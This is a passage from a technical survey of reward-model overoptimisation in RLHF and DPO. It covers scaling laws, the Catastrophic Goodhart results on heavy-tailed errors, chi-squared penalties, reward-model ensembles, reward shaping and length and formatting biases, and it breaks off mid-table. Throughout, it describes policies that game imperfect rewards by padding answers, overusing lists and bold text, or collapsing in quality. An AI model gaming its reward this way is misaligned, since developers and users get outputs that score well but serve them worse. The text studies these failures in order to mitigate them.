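DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, using seven KL coefficients for each. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

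Win rates rose and then fell as lower KL coefficients let the policies move further from the reference model. When the coefficient was low, the best result often came after about 25% of the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

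The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the first curve. The data thus support a hump-shaped curve, but do not show which formula to use when extrapolating beyond the hump.

The usual training statistics did not predict over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards in ranking the pairs was clearly related to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both the training statistics and the win rate. Win rates at first improved as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and declined only after it had fallen further, so a drop in that probability was not a simple warning sign either.

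Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss not determining a unique policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model, and two contradictory labels, with A preferred to B in one and B preferred to A in the other. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% of the time each therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.5% of the time and C, which nobody has judged, 99% of the time. The second policy is about 1 nat from the reference model. PPO's KL penalty would discourage that shift because it applies to whatever the policy writes, whereas the DPO loss here depends only on the probabilities of A and B.

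The researchers tested whether this happens in training by building a small decision tree with three choices at each step and a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made the two labelled paths less likely and moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, so the flaw is not limited to language models.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple selection problem. It has these parts:

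- Every possible answer has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p.
- The developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.
- The starting policy picks a suitable answer without regard to its reward, so it earns μ on average.
- The trained policy uses the comparisons to pick a better answer, while keeping its average KL divergence from the starting policy within a budget K.

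Whatever reward model or algorithm the developer uses, the average gain over μ satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives one limit for K and another for M, and the smaller one applies. To raise the average reward, the policy has to shift probability towards better answers, which costs KL. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The sum of the two terms is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). This limit is proportional to √K, or d, which agrees with the almost straight start of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

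The limit for M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The developer has no information about answers outside the comparisons, so their expected reward is still μ. At best, the policy picks the best suitable answer from the comparisons. The expected maximum of N such rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and the 1 in the formula covers the option of giving an answer with an average reward instead.

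Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly because M is inside a logarithm and a square root. When p = 1 and the KL budget is large enough not to matter, 10,000 comparisons give log(1 + 2M) = 9.9 and limit the gain to 4.45σ. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 14.5 and the limit is 5.39σ, so a hundred times as many labels raise the limit by about 21%. At p = 0.01, the same increase in labels raises it by 37%, from a lower base. If the KL budget stays at 6 nats, the limit is 3.46σ in all these cases except p = 0.01 with 10,000 comparisons, where the amount of data reduces it to 3.26σ.

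Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve a gain of the same order as the upper bound. With 10,000 comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among 141 answers, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer that its KL budget allows. For large M and K, this achieves a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). As M grows with p fixed, the gain is eventually at least about 71% (1/√2) of the upper bound, but the shortfall can be larger for datasets of ordinary size. For example, at p = 0.01, with 1,000,000 comparisons and no limit from K, the formula gives a gain of 2.30σ, compared with an upper bound of 4.45σ. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels don't change this result in the limit, although smaller datasets lose more to the noise.

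They therefore advise developers to let the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Nobody can measure p directly for real prompts, so the formula cannot give a budget in nats, only a rough idea of how much to change one. A hundredfold increase in comparisons adds log 100 = 4.6 nats to the upper limit and half that, 2.3 nats, to the limit reached by the ranking method. A team whose best-of-n results peaked at 6 nats with 10,000 comparisons might start looking for the new peak between 8.3 and 10.6 nats with a million. PPO would need a larger budget because it uses KL less efficiently.

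The theory explains why quality plateaus but not why it declines. The proxy in the ranking proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels. For such a proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward under any policy, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models are imperfect estimates, and the size of their errors determines how far quality falls after the peak.

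### Testing the logarithm

For their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model based on Llama and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, increased n in best-of-n sampling, and recorded the highest average gold gain. They then fitted a straight line to those peaks against several functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each fit explains, for three of the settings:

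| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

Without noise, the predicted form reached an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% therefore describes clean labels. In the noisy tests, where about a third of the labels differed from the clean ones, R² was closer to 0.95. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their proxy rewards, which approximates the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty.

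The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They cannot always separate √log M from log M, because the two curves, when matched at both ends of this range, differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest proxy, the difference in fit was not statistically significant. Each fit also has a free slope and intercept, so it tests the shape of the growth but not the size of the ceiling or the 21% in the example above. The fits concern the height of the peak, so they do not directly test the advice about KL budgets, which depends on the peak's position.

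Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the improvement may come from this greater variety, and a team that buys more comparisons on the same prompts could see a smaller improvement.

The assumptions hold only loosely. In the four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were not normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad answers. The law still fitted, which suggests that it can hold when the scores depart somewhat from a normal distribution. The independence assumption is a bigger simplification, because it means that a comparison gives no information about any answer outside the pair. Every evaluation prompt in the experiments was new, so the whole gain came from the reward model generalising to answers that were not in its training comparisons. The parameter p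 represents this generalisation without explaining it, and a reward model that generalises better could improve faster than the formula predicts.

### The gold score is also a model

All of these curves rely on another model to measure quality. In the riddle above, Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, the usual solution, so their data count this as an improvement. If the proxy and the gold model both score the same feature too highly, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score.

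Such shared errors are likely when the models are closely related. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both their proxies and their gold model, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep their results from transferring. Aouad and colleagues reduce this concern by using Qwen proxies with a Llama-based gold model. GPT-4, which judged the summaries produced after DPO training, also has biases.

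Anthropic's researchers used a different design, which Lambert describes in the same lecture. They split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of the models. If that model's score rises above the other's, the policy is exploiting errors specific to that model. Both models are trained on real human labels, so the design needs no artificial gold standard. But both also pick up any mistakes that the annotators make consistently. Only fresh human judgments of the final answers, preferably by people with time to check them, can reveal these mistakes.

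Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The curves may not hold for models that can.

### Small distances and large errors

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether the change does harm. Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes the policy begin every answer that way. The KL divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If training instead makes a dangerous answer a thousand times as likely, from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. A KL limit that allows the first change would also allow the second.

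*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that policies trained with a KL penalty over-optimised at distances from the starting point where policies restricted to familiar kinds of answers did not. The restricted policies kept improving even further out, so over-optimisation depended on whether the reward model could score the new answers accurately rather than on distance.

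In theory, a KL limit can give no protection at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Suppose that under the reference model this chance is 1/t³, and that the policy learns to produce an answer above the threshold with probability 10/t. The average proxy reward then rises by roughly 10 or more, whatever the value of t. The table compares the cost with that of a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1:

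| Threshold t | Share of answers affected | KL, heavy-tailed error | KL, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | about 500,000 nats |

With the heavy-tailed error, a higher threshold lets the policy achieve the same proxy gain with a smaller KL divergence, because it needs the extreme answers less often. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so true quality need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They do not claim that ordinary training would find such policies.

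Current reward models do not seem to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so some with even higher rewards may exist.

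Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true quality.

Their counterexample shows how dependence can remove the guarantee. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within 1 of the average it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, a proxy reward of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error, since a truly excellent answer of that score is about a one-in-a-billion event. As the policy pursues ever higher proxy rewards, average quality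 approaches 1, the upper edge of that middle range, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers the better ones need a smaller error to reach a given proxy reward.)

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of heavy-tailed rewards in actual training. They optimised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a small proxy and used a stronger Skywork reward model as the gold score. To make the tails heavier, they raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At the eighth power, rewards of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The gold reward declined less with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises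 large increases in probability more severely.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately created these tails and do not claim that ordinary reward models have them. The transformation does not change the order of the answers, so best-of-n would select the same answers at every power, and the altered reward model would score the same as the original on a ranking benchmark.

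## Limiting how hard the policy optimises the reward

A developer who knows that a reward model overvalues bulleted lists can correct that fault. Often, though, nobody knows which fault the policy will exploit until it has done so. Some remedies work without that knowledge, by keeping the policy close to familiar answers, discounting scores that look unreliable, or making very high scores worth less.

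### The KL penalty and early stopping

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main way to limit optimisation in practice. Its coefficient, β, determines how far the policy moves before training settles. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the proxy reward is a·d, the penalised objective is a·d − βd², which is highest at d = a/(2β). With a = 1, the policy settles at a KL divergence of 25 nats when β is 0.1 and 6.25 nats when β is 0.2.

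In Gao and colleagues' setup, the penalty acted much like early stopping, so ending an unpenalised run at 6.25 nats would have given about the same gold reward. The penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at the same distance but no higher gold reward, so the penalty only made the training curve more misleading. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

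If early stopping and the penalty work equally well, early stopping needs less compute and memory. One run produces checkpoints at many distances from the reference model, whereas each new value of β needs another run with the reference model in memory throughout. The advantage of the penalty is that it slows the policy's movement away from the reference model during training, so the exact stopping time matters less.

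Later results fit this account. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in two-epoch PPO runs, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent any decline with a single reward model. The final policy was then significantly worse than it could have been, probably because a penalty that strong holds the policy well short of its peak.

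### Choosing when to stop

Without a gold reward, a team can save checkpoints and have people or a separate language model compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's. Fu and colleagues did this ten times per epoch on 256 prompts. A win rate from that many prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but too large to find the exact peak.

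The reward model's scores can make this check more informative. The Bradley–Terry formula converts them into a prediction of how often people will prefer a new answer to a reference answer. Fu and colleagues found that these predictions matched the judged win rate well until reward hacking began. If the predicted win rate is 90% and the judged win rate is 70%, training has probably gone too far.

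A cheaper check is to score the answers with a second reward model that the policy doesn't train on, as Anthropic did by training one reward model on each half of its preference data. The choice of second model matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) selected the best of n answers with one reward model and rescored the winners with others. Reward models built on the same pretrained network as the first also overestimated the winners' quality, while those built on separately pretrained networks gave them much lower scores. Anthropic's two models shared their pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated how much the first model overestimated the answers' quality.

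### A penalty on rare answers

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The logarithm makes extreme changes cheap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalise the factor itself, which amounts to using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

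An answer that has become a thousand times as likely adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average each time the policy gives it.

This penalty is directly related to reward errors. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on answers from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most 0.1 times the square root of the average factor. The average error is therefore at most 0.2 when the average factor is 4, and at most 1 when it is 100.

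KL divergence gives no such guarantee. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.002 nats but increases the average factor from about 100,000 to 10 million. The χ² penalty is therefore larger for the more extreme exploit.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). χPO keeps the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can push some answers' probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that removes the reward model. χPO also clips the difference between the two implied rewards.

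The first section described an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies under the two penalties treat it very differently:

| Score above every other answer | KL penalty | χ² and KL penalties together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% of answers | 8.8 in a million |
| 2 | 99.8% of answers | 18 in a million |

The cost is that a rare answer that fully deserves its high score is held back just as firmly.

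Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers, of which two are rare. With ten comparisons, there is about a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The labels then cannot show which of them is good, and the reward model may get them the wrong way round. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies for that mistaken reward model are:

| Answer | True quality | Learned score | Starting policy | DPO | χPO |
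|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B (rare) | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| C (rare) | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average quality | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO makes both A and D less likely, although they are the only answers in the data. This is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Here χPO avoids it for the better of the two answers. A larger β would also make DPO choose C less often, but it would keep the policy closer to its starting point even where the reward model is right.

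In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise Reddit posts. The figures are win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

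At the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO helps when β is too low or training runs too long. Part of this benefit comes from χPO applying a stronger penalty at the same β, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much. χPO delayed the decline but did not prevent it, losing 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05.

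This method may work less well for long answers than for short ones such as summaries. Small changes in each token's probability multiply, so the χ² term can penalise a small change spread evenly across a long answer as heavily as a large jump in one token's probability.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If their errors differ, an answer that exploits one of them should get a lower score from the others. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 5, 5 and 1, and give answer B a score of 3 each:

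| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | 3 | A |
| Median | 5 | 3 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | B |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.78 | 3 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.89 | 3 | B |

The last three rules are pessimistic: they lower an answer's score when the models' scores differ. This helps if the third model's low score reflects a real fault that the others missed, but if that score is wrong, pessimism steers the policy away from a better answer. The result also depends on the variance coefficient. With 0.1 instead of 0.5, A scores 3.31 and wins. The coefficient's effect depends in turn on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

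Taking the minimum score requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. If the third model subtracts 10 from both answers' scores, its score is always the lowest and the other two models have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the reward model's training loss to pull the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

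Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five 44-million-parameter reward models on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold score. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

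In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance led to no over-optimisation. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average.

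With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it, with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked better than ensembles of three.

During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. Growing disagreement could therefore also serve as a warning to stop training.

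Five 8-billion-parameter reward models take 80 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for one, and all five have to score every answer. They need no extra human labels.

### When the models share their errors

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue.

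Reward models agreed even less as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, especially with a weak KL penalty. Those from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely with each other, so part of their error came from the shared network. Ensembles from five pretraining runs therefore did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both did better than a single model. The gap remained with larger models.

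Policies still exploited some reward errors even with the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble had learned to favour these outputs from the same human labels, and combining their scores does not expose an error they share. For example, if three reward models all give a padded answer a score of 5, the mean and minimum are both 5 and the variance is 0.

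Coste and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to reveal such failures. Their gold model was also trained on human preferences, so if it had picked up a bias towards padding from annotators, the experiment would have counted padding as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and examined the answers themselves. They also found that taking the minimum score worked worse than the other ways of combining scores, whereas it did well in Coste and colleagues' experiment. Penalising the variance or standard deviation of the scores has more consistent support across the two studies.

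Few teams can pretrain five models for an ensemble. They could instead build reward models on pretrained networks from different developers. These should differ more than reward models that vary only in random seed, but they would still share any errors caused by faults in the labels.

### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble needs less computation if its reward models share most of their network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter network. In PPO, this gave gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, after one epoch of reward-model training instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which an ensemble of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than one that varied only the final layer. In both designs, the ensemble members share a pretrained network, so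 Eisenstein and colleagues' concern about shared errors applies fully.

WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one network. The developer still has to train every member, but PPO then runs only one reward model. For linear models, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the scores, so a linear version of WARM would prefer answer A in the example above. For deep networks, this equivalence holds only approximately. After averaging, the developer can no longer measure disagreement between the members, and so cannot add a variance penalty. The members also normally have to start from the same pretrained network, because weights from unrelated networks don't correspond to one another.

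Other methods estimate a single reward model's uncertainty mathematically and train the policy against the lowest plausible reward. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these estimates cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons and miss errors that come from the pretrained network.

### Flattening high scores

Reward shaping transforms the score before the policy trains on it. Fu and colleagues argue that the transformed reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), passes the difference from a reference answer's score through the logistic function:

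shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. PAR averages it over several reference answers, ten by default, although one was enough for good results. This takes little extra computation, since the team can generate and score the reference answers in advance.

| r − r_ref | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
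| 8 | 0.9997 |

The policy starts with a reward difference near 0, where the shaping curve is steepest and learning is fastest. Suppose it later finds a trick that raises the difference from 4 to 8. At the KL coefficient of 0.005 used in the experiments, an unshaped gain of 4 would offset the penalty for moving 800 nats. The shaped gain is 0.018, which offsets the penalty for only 3.5 nats. Shaping therefore makes the same KL penalty much stronger once scores are high. It doesn't stop the policy from exploiting tricks that raise the reward lower on the curve, and with one reference answer it never changes which answer best-of-n selects.

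PAR also helps PPO's value model, because large, widely varying rewards are harder to predict and the prediction errors lead to erratic updates. In Fu and colleagues' loss curves, the value model is much steadier with PAR. Their theorem adds little to this evidence, because it only bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 1,000,000 at their discount factor γ of 0.999.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. PAR carries less of this risk than, say, a politeness bonus, because it transforms the existing score without adding a term.

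### Several remedies in one test

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other remedies on the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using PPO for one epoch. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The first column of results is the win rate over the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and the second is the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation:

| Treatment of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
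|---|---|---|
| No PPO (supervised model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by its running mean and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a logistic function | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM, five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

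Clipping may have failed because its limits move with the running mean, so the upper limit rises as the policy's scores increase. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum, by contrast, always gives a number from 0 to 1.

A careful team would gain less from reward shaping than the table suggests. A 0.1% win rate means the policy trained without shaping had collapsed, and anyone checking the answers would have stopped training much earlier. The KL coefficient was also very low, and Fu and colleagues' test shows that a higher one helps.

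They then compared PAR with the unchanged reward on a second dataset and four base models. PPO with the unchanged reward eventually got worse on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3 4B, both versions improved gradually and PAR made little difference. GPT-5-nano judged these runs. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 comparisons from the PAR runs and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano.

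PAR also had a smaller effect with GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the value model, which GRPO doesn't have. Another reason could be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the reward differences that PAR had shrunk.

The best-supported benefit of these methods is that the policy stays good for longer during training. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run, and χPO barely beat DPO at its usual setting. However, PAR's shaped reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a team can stop training around the start of that plateau without running repeated outside evaluations.

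## Finding and correcting what the reward model overvalues

KL penalties, ensembles and reward shaping leave the reward model's faults in place. A team that knows which features the reward model overvalues can correct the reward itself. Length and formatting are the best-studied of these features.

### How length gets into the reward

Longer answers often contain more information, so some preference for them is reasonable. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that training takes this preference much further than the labels do. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three datasets:

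| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after PPO | Reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | A model prompted to write good and bad answers | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2% there is a rough figure because answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped, but a run with a stronger KL penalty still gave only 15%.

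The WebGPT labels favour longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. It kept scoring the two answers in most pairs about equally. Where it scored one answer much higher, labellers had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it gave a much higher score to the answer labellers had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one.

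They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Policies trained on this formula beat the supervised model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. Language models judged these comparisons, but any bias they have toward long answers cannot explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to add description to reach the target length. A correction for length therefore has to remove padding without removing useful detail.

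### Bold text, lists and emojis

Comparing preferred and rejected answers cannot show whether formatting causes the preference, because well-formatted answers may also be better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, got around this for automated judges by taking answers with a given feature, removing only that feature, and asking each judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would prefer the original about 50% of the time. With 200 pairs per feature, the results included:

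| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Biases differ between judges, so a correction that suits one reward model can be wrong for another. Retraining FsfairX to reduce other biases strengthened its preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues have weaker evidence about people's biases, which comes only from existing labels. Users of a public comparison site preferred answers that were longer and had more bold text and lists, but did not prefer answers with more emojis or links.

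A few hundred bad labels are enough to create such a bias. The researchers started with 71,600 pairs, removed every answer that contained the feature they were testing, and then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Adding about 500 of these pairs (0.7%) raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0% and for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. Policies trained on fresh answers picked up the bias faster. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts added about as much formatting as DPO on a fixed set of 60,000.

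### Penalties, balanced data and separate heads

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, this penalty stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting answers won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO.

Balancing the data by length worked very well on one dataset and badly on the others. The researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer answers no longer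 won more often in the training data.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their network has two output layers, or heads, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. If a 400-token answer beats a 200-token one, the network can fit that label by raising either score. A second loss, calculated over each batch, settles which one:

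length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score tracks length perfectly. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies at equal answer length, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not affect the result. Policies trained with *ODIN* scored highest, followed by those trained with a length penalty and then those trained on the uncorrected reward.

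Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers, so many batches contain none and the correlation is undefined. They grouped the formatted answers together and skipped the extra loss for batches without any. The table compares this with deleting every pair that contains bold text or lists, which removed 57% of the data. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, without the pairs where only one answer has the formatting:

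| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Delete formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
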